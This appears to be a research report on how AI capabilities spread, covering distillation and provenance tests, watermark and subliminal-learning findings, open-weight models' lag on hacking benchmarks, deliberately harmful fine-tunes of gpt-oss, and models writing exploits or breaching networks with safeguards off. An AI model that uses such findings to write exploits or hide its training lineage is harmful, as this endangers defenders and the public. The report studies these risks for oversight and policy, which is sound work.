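OpenAI revealed much less about its first reasoning model, o1. But when it introduced the model on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning and showed that results improved both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. Rivals could learn from this that the approach worked and roughly where to put their computing power.

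DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after the debut of OpenAI's o1. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after that debut, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper explaining the method. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024.

DeepSeek's method was fairly simple. In one experiment, it gave an existing model problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers written in the required format. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek also reported that two more elaborate methods had not worked well for it, one that searched through many possible lines of reasoning and one that graded each step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used methods like these.

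Moonshot AI published a similar method, for its Kimi k1.5 model, on the same day that DeepSeek published R1. Both companies had found that they didn't need the elaborate methods. This looks very much like one of Merton's multiples. The two developers reached the same result after starting from the same published research, similar hardware and the same announcement by OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much the announcement contributed. DeepSeek had published a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already working in this direction. The American allegation that it distilled OpenAI's models makes the announcement's effect even harder to judge. OpenAI's success probably persuaded DeepSeek and Moonshot to invest more in an approach they already knew about, and may have saved them some months.

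DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning stage at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the model it started from. Neither figure includes salaries or the earlier experiments from which its researchers learned what to do. Those experiments can cost far more than the final training. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments and other development rather than the final training of released models. A follower who knows which approach works can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, which saves money beyond any fall in the price of computing.

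### How fast the cost falls

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the most widely cited estimate of algorithmic progress. They analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, the computation needed falls 2.8-fold each year. If the price of computation also halves every two years, the cost of reaching that level falls about fourfold a year, and the actor with $1 million in the earlier example would wait about 3.3 years.

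Small developers may not benefit this much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues tested important innovations one at a time and found that most saved little computation. Most of the total gain came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and its advantage over older designs grows with computation. Large developers therefore gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones. Estimates based on the largest models may overstate how fast a group with little computing power can catch up.

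In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, reported that he could train a model as good as GPT-2 for about $73. He estimated that the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost therefore fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so this rate may not apply to the models of 2026.

These estimates cover a single training run by a developer who already knows the method. They exclude the search for that method, which an announcement or a published paper can suddenly shorten, as DeepSeek's paper did for reasoning models. They also reflect help from leading developers, because others can now train on better data, some of it written by stronger models. If the leaders stopped publishing research and selling access to their models, the cost of catching up would probably fall more slowly.

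The acquisition rate λ for independent development therefore rises over time. A group with almost no chance of building a capability this year may have a good chance in three or four years, even if nobody leaks anything to it. Withholding a model can still delay the capability's spread for those years, but each further year of withholding adds less delay as more groups get close to building their own.

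## Finding out where a capability came from

When DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI introduced o1, outsiders could see that the two models did about equally well in competition mathematics. They could not tell from the scores how DeepSeek had achieved this. A developer whose model matches another may have copied the other model's weights, trained on its answers, or built its own model independently.

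The developer's own records would be the best evidence, because they show what data it used and how the weights changed during training. But investigators rarely see them, so researchers have looked for traces in the models themselves. The three histories should leave different traces.

| How the second model came about | Common ancestry in the weights | Traces of the first model's answers |
|---|---|---|
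| Copied, perhaps with further training | Yes | Usually |
| Trained on the first model's answers | No, unless both started from the same base model | Yes, if the answers made up enough of the training |
| Built separately | No | Only what came in with AI text from the web |

One model can have several of these histories. The s1 model, for instance, was a copy of Qwen trained on Gemini's answers, so an investigator would have to check each possible source.

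Statistical tests of origin start from a null hypothesis, an innocent explanation that the investigator rejects only if the evidence against it is strong. The result is usually a p-value, the chance of finding at least as strong a trace if the innocent explanation were true. An investigator who accuses every model with a p-value below 0.01 will wrongly accuse about 1% of innocent models. Rejecting a null hypothesis rules out only the explanation it describes, and that explanation varies considerably between tests.

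### Common ancestry in the weights

Developers start training a language model from random numbers. Each layer of the model contains thousands of small calculating units in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models that started from different random numbers. But if somebody trains a finished model further, unit 500 in the new version will still resemble unit 500 in the old one.

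*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test. For each unit in one model, a program finds the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matching units are in the same positions. The null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random numbers, in which case the positions would agree no more often than by chance.

Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 that were related, including pairs with a model made by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu, which leaked from Mistral in 2024, descends from Llama 2.

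Someone who deliberately disguises a copy can defeat this test, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one that is harder to fool and can compare models with different architectures. The second test has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were distributed much as true p-values would be.

A model trained on another model's answers, a method called distillation, counts as independent in both tests because its weights started from their own random values. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights and Anthropic has Claude's, so Anthropic could in principle check whether K3 contains a copy of Claude. But American officials have accused Moonshot of distillation, which this comparison could neither support nor refute.

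### Traces of the training order

Investigators often can't get the suspect model's weights and can only send it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorise text better when it appears late in training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the order is random and specific to one training run. The owner of the original model gives its training texts to the suspect model and checks whether it predicts the later ones more accurately.

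The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, so there should be no link with the order, even if the suspect trained on the same texts in a different order. The link is very weak in real derivatives (a correlation between 0.001 and 0.1), but it becomes clear over enough texts. For more than 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test also suggested that the makers of one widely used Pythia model had trained it on a different dataset from the one in its documentation.

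Few companies will show outsiders their training data, let alone the order in which it was used. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The derivatives they tested were made by further training or by merging models, so the results do not establish how well the test would detect a model trained only on the original's answers.

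### Matching a student to its teacher

To detect distillation, an investigator can measure how well the suspect predicts a possible teacher's answers. The difficulty is that some teachers write in a way that any model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, deal with this by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They calculate each model's average "surprise" at the teacher's answers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token:

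score = surprise of the earlier version − surprise of the suspect

Suppose the suspect model's surprise is 0.8 on both teacher A's and teacher B's answers, so the two teachers tie. If the earlier version's surprise was 1.2 on A's answers and 0.9 on B's, surprise has fallen by 0.4 for A and only 0.1 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves. For one small student, 32 training examples were enough. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for each of seven public models whose makers had openly trained them on R1's answers. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method never identified R1. Developers that hide their models' reasoning therefore also remove the evidence this test works best with.

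Picking the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains the teacher. To measure false accusations, Rawat and colleagues removed the real teacher from the list and counted how often the method wrongly named one of the others. This happened for none of the 19 students when the researchers set the threshold using the real teacher's other students, but for 5 of the 19 when they set it without any of that teacher's students. An investigation of an unfamiliar teacher would be more like the second case, and a 26% error rate is far too high to support an accusation.

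The researchers also applied the method to models whose history is unknown. It pointed to R1 as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and to o1 or an earlier QwQ model as a possible teacher of R1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, but the paper calls these results preliminary and insufficient for definite conclusions. For example, the method ranked R1 and the earlier QwQ model highest as possible teachers of OpenAI's own gpt-oss. This could mean that OpenAI had trained on Chinese models' answers, or that all these models carry traces of o1. The ranking could also be meaningless, because the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was the much older GPT-2.

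In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) tried to measure directly how models behave when they haven't been distilled from a given teacher. They trained one group of comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and another only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. With one teacher and one type of student, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. For a model as large as Kimi K3, training even a few such comparison models would be extremely expensive.

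### Watermarks that survive in a student

A developer can prepare better evidence in advance by putting a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, in everything its model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which a program randomly marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before each word and nudges the model towards green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the secret key that determines the green words can count them. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 words of unwatermarked text should contain about 100 green words, and the chance of 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000.

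A student model can pick up a watermark from its teacher's text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a model on text only 5% of which was watermarked, and could still detect the watermark with a p-value below one in 100,000. They needed the student's weights to do this. Detecting a watermark from a student's answers alone is harder, and in October 2026 researchers at Meta described a better way to do it.

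In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) compare the real key with 999 decoys that the teacher's owner never used. They have the teacher write text under each key. They then use a small separate model to compute the direction in which training on each batch of text would push that model's weights, and do the same for the suspect's text. After removing the directions that unrelated models have in common, they rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. Under the null hypothesis that the suspect's text contains no information about the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

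The researchers trained 1,200 student models in mathematics for each watermark setting. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The previous best method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the models the test missed had failed to learn the mathematics. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than guessing when a tenth or less of the training examples were watermarked. It also detected almost none of the mathematics models when the researchers gave them programming questions. Some kinds of later training can weaken the signal too, so a negative result does not rule out that a model was trained on watermarked text.

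Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, to comply with the European Union's AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the method changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between equally good words. Short passages, strictly factual passages and computer code contain few such choices, so they leave less room for the watermark. Kimi K3 came out a month before the announcement, so the watermark cannot show whether Moonshot trained that model on Claude's answers. The watermark may also be of limited use in similar cases later, because coding was one of the main skills that Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting. But other large developers have signed the same European code of practice as Anthropic, so investigators should have more watermarks to look for in future.

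Finding a watermark in a student shows that the teacher's text probably got into its training data, but not how it got there. The student's developer may have questioned the teacher, bought a dataset from someone who had, or collected the text from public websites. Sander and colleagues also mention that workers paid to write training examples may secretly use a chatbot. A test that works when only 5% of the training text is watermarked is more likely to detect this kind of accidental use than one that needs far more. Watermarks can also mislead. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) points out that somebody can imitate a model's watermark in text the model never wrote.

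### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model can acquire a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removes everything except numbers. After training on the lists, the student is much more likely to say that its favourite animal is a cat. Cloud and colleagues generally found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

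An investigator therefore cannot rule out a teacher's influence just because they read the training data and found nothing suspicious. The effect also seems too unreliable to serve as a test of ancestry, although a trait that had passed through lists of numbers would suggest a common base model.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-weight models and found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the size of the addition and on the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them. The original model mentioned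 wolves in 9%. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the researchers could not check whether the same explanation covers Cloud's results with OpenAI's models.

A shared quirk is therefore weak evidence that one model derives from another, and not finding one is no evidence that the models are unrelated. Subliminal learning would also be a poor way to look for Claude's influence in Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 presumably started from a different base model.

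### Why resemblance misleads

The similarity between two models' outputs that first leads many people to suspect distillation can be misleading, even when it is measured carefully. When Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to the next token, Llama 2 was closer to two separately trained models than to CodeLlama, which Meta had made from Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that separate models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

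AI text on the web makes it harder to tell whether a model was distilled from another, because even a developer that has never used ChatGPT will train on some of its writing. Suppose 90% of models distilled from ChatGPT use a certain phrase, but so do 60% of unrelated models, because they were trained on the same web text. An investigator who first put the probability of distillation at 50% should raise it only to 60% after finding the phrase, since 90 / (90 + 60) = 60%. The phrase would have been much stronger evidence in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the web still held little of its writing.

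Testing many models also produces false accusations. If an investigator applies a test with a 1% false positive rate to 200 unrelated models, it will wrongly flag about two of them, and the chance that it flags at least one is 87%. If the investigator also tests four models that really are students and the test catches three, about two of the five flagged models will be unrelated. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the expected number of false accusations to 0.2, but the test would probably miss more of the real students. A flag is much stronger evidence if the investigator already had a separate reason to suspect that model, such as account records.

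### Influence that leaves no trace

All of these tests check for weights or text that passed from one model to another, but ideas can pass between developers without either. Suppose an engineer joins a rival company and remembers which training methods worked at the old one. The rival trains a model from new random weights on its own data and never queries the older model. Every test should then find the two models independent, which would be correct under each test's null hypothesis. But the new model would still depend causally on the old one, because its developer used knowledge from the first company.

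The same is true if the rival learned the method from a published paper. Investigators would have to rely on emails, laboratory notes, employment records and the people involved. Even these may not show where the method came from, since an engineer may not know which of her ideas came from her last job. Security researchers have a similar problem with the Equation Group's tools. They can tell from matching code that a Chinese group had a copy, but not how the group got it.

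The effect of news that something works is even harder to trace, because everyone in the field hears it at once. Measuring how much OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped DeepSeek would require knowing what DeepSeek would have done without it, which can't be determined from R1's weights or answers.

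## Measuring how long a capability takes to spread

Anyone can count the days between the releases of o1 and the DeepSeek model that matched it in mathematics, even though outsiders may never learn how DeepSeek did it. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have to prepare after a dangerous capability appears. For AI models, researchers usually measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, because an attacker can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

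### Matching an open model to an older closed one

A researcher tests a new open-weight model, finds the closed model that first did equally well on the same tests, and subtracts the release dates. The method fits in one line, as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it:

lag = D − T

Here D is the day the open-weight model came out, and T is the first day a closed model scored at least as high. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

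In July 2026 Britain's AISI applied the same method to hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with a series of closed models on 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

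GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was 131 days. The two models also matched at each of the four grades of difficulty, which is more convincing than an equal average alone, because one model could have done better on the easy tasks and the other on the hard ones.

AISI then tested the models on simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a long attack without help. In the 32-step attack that AISI later used to test Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025. That makes the lag 6.7 months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than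 the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks.

A skilled hacker who wanted help with individual tasks waited about four months for an open-weight equivalent, while someone who wanted a model to run the whole attack waited nearly seven months. In AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The evidence that open-weight models are catching up looks weaker for long attacks than for short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not the best closed model at hacking even at release. DeepSeek's lag was therefore more than seven months on long attacks, and the claim that open models have got closer on these attacks depends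 largely on GLM-5.2.

### Other estimates

The American institute CAISI reached similar figures for GLM-5.2 with a different calculation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who have answered different questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

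A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, as AISI also found. In overall ability, it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

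Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) write that the same evaluation showed the gap widening, whereas AISI reported in July that it was narrowing. The institutes measured different things, since CAISI's figure for DeepSeek covers five fields and AISI's covers only hacking. A single new release can also reverse the apparent trend, so these trends are weak evidence of how the gap is changing.

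Epoch AI's estimate depends less on single releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last day when no model in the world was clearly better. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag between the two days averaged four months, compared with three for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

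A daily average of the lag is fairer than a comparison made on a model's release day. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking on the day it was released. If no better open-weight model had followed for two months, the lag would have grown to six months.

Epoch's answer also depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Under this lenient rule, it can still count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, since both scores could be off by several points. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have a higher reported score, the average lag would have been six months.

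A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier rises 8 points in about seven months.

Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking from about fifteen tests, most of which involve writing exploits, according to its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* used this index to place GLM-5.3. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, had earlier estimated the lag at 5.7 months, using 291 hacking tasks and the help of ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

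| Source | Open-weight model | Tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best on each day | Overall ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
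| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | Hacking | 5.7 months |

These estimates all fall between four and eight months, close agreement for such different methods. They apply to people with enough hardware to run the largest open-weight models. For people with a single consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate of up to a year. The hacking estimates can't be applied to biology, because nobody has shown that open-weight models catch up at the same speed there.

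### What distorts the estimates

The choice of tasks can make the lag disappear or double. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two closed models released before it show how much the tests differ.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
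| Repairing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 is clearly behind Opus 4.8 on the lower three tests, where scores are further from the maximum. It showed no lag on the science questions, but every model gets nearly everything right on the first two tests, so these can no longer be used to tell which model is better.

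PortBench is also the only one of the five tests that CAISI has kept private. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test, and scores then rise faster than ability. Z.AI claimed that its GLM-5.2 fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.AI could not have prepared for.

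Epoch has seen the same pattern and warns that its own four-month figure may be too short as a result. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions an error that can overstate the gap. Testers often reach open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores.

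How hard the testers try matters even more. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's allowance from two million to ten million tokens per task, the length of the tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of a human expert's work. Lyptus estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger allowance was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than any lag in the first table. A comparison is meaningless unless both models get a similar allowance, and it isn't obvious what "similar" should mean.

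AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but token prices vary widely between models. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts narrow the gap on steps that the cheaper model sometimes completes, but don't help with steps it can never complete. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Even a simple instruction can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out the wording that Z.AI recommends.

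Using release dates introduces a different error, because a closed model exists before the public hears of it. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, and Epoch notes that the leading laboratories still do not always release their most capable models. If a company had a working model three months before releasing it, a measured lag of four months is seven months from the capability's first appearance. Open-weight developers also have their models before release, so Z.AI may have been behind by less time than the public was.

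Finally, the method works only on capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, so difficult capabilities are the most likely to be missing from the average delay. Suppose closed models reach new levels in January, March and May, and by July open-weight models have matched the first two, each after four months. The average in July is four months. If open-weight models don't match the May level until the following January, the average rises to more than five months.

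AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports closed models' results from the end of that year on a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody can measure the lag for this capability until an open-weight model matches the Astra models' result.

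### A shorter lag can be a larger gap

A lag in months does not show how much better the leading model is. That depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If the capability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead is better by a factor of

2^(L/d)

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured hacking ability by the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It estimated from models released up to 2025 that this length doubled every eight months or faster. With a doubling time of eight months, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its followers can. If the doubling time falls to four months, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long, so the gap in ability is larger even though the lag is three months shorter.

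| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

This makes AISI's narrowing lag somewhat harder to interpret. If ability doubles every eight months, the 2025 lag of six to ten months corresponds to a 1.7- to 2.4-fold gap in ability. If it doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus estimated, the 2026 lag of four to seven months corresponds to a 1.6- to 2.3-fold gap. On these figures, open-weight models came two or three months closer but hardly gained in relative ability. The calculation is rough because the two doubling times come from different sets of tasks and overlapping periods, but it shows that a shorter lag need not mean that followers are catching up.

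The factor matters most to defenders who race attackers to find software flaws, but the number of months is more useful to a hospital that needs half a year to replace its old computers.

### What a release adds

Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to compare the model with the tools people already have, rather than with the frontier. A model months behind the frontier may still give many people a capability they never had, while one close to it may add little if they can already download something similar. The risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools is called marginal risk.

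*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a way to assess how much risk a model adds. The assessor first specifies the threat, including who would misuse the model and how, and then establishes what risk exists without the model and what defences are in place. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that the model increases that risk and asks how easily defences could adapt. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

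Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies, and 20 succeed. If a new open-weight model would raise that to 22, its marginal risk is the two extra break-ins a year. If the companies' defenders also use the model and bring the total down to 18, the marginal risk is negative.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier research on misuse, they found that most studies had skipped some of the steps. A study might show that a model gives dangerous biological information without checking whether a web search gives the same. They saw clear evidence that open image models had made it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but the models of that time could do far less than those of 2026.

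The hardest part is choosing what to compare the release with. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, which people could already pay to use. But GLM-5.2, set up as a user would find it, refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI gave it. For an attacker whom a closed model's safeguards would have blocked, it could therefore be more useful than you would expect from its scores, as could Kimi K3.

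Small additions can also build up over many releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. An assessor can catch this buildup by also comparing the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

OpenAI trained deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss before release and compared them with other models. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on problems relevant to creating a biological threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles from cybersecurity competitions.

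Both versions did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for "High" capability in these fields. That result helps show how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but not its marginal risk, since o3 was available only through OpenAI. To assess marginal risk, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from other developers and concluded that it might add slightly to what such models could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. Scores on Epoch's index fit this conclusion. The larger gpt-oss model, without any harmful training, scored 140.8, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145.8.

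Few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computing power or knowledge of the model, so the company's failure to get further is reasonably strong evidence about what others could have done in 2025, though not about later years. But OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and it measured danger by test scores, which may be a poor guide to what a person could do with the model in a laboratory.

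### Whether access becomes ability

The most direct test is to give a model to some people and not others, then compare how many succeed. AISI did this by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. AISI reports that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with a model, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did.

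Carrying out instructions is harder than writing them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues tested 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic material.

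Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in four.

The trial does rule out the large effect that some people feared. If access to a model had let a quarter of such novices finish, about 19 of the 77 would have finished, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely. For most beginners in 2025, a model that could explain every step did not replace laboratory practice.

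But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. The results are compatible with anything from a fall in the success rate of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, which would nearly double it. If access had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

The models may have helped a little on the separate tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is better treated as a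 reason for a larger trial than as a finding.

The result also applies only to the models and people in the trial. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and the novices may not have known what to ask or when to distrust an answer. Five beginners finished with only the internet, and a 5% success rate is still a concern if many people try. People with a few years of laboratory training have fewer manual skills to learn and may gain more from a model that can correct mistakes. They are also more likely than complete beginners to seriously attempt this work, but the trial did not include them.

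## How exploit-writing AI reached the public in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI that did almost as well on some of the same tests. Testers measured both models and several released in between, so the spread of exploit-writing ability is unusually well documented. It is less clear how GLM-5.3 gained this ability or how much harm has followed.

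### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

To break in through a flaw that nobody has reported, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit for it. By early 2026, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Firefox, its Opus 4.6 model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

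Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to trusted defenders to let them find and repair flaws first. The programme began with eleven organisations and up to $100 million of free use. By Anthropic's count, it has uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Critics suspected another motive for withholding the model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing power to serve more customers. That shortage may have played a part, but it would not explain why Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, still blocked most hacking requests.

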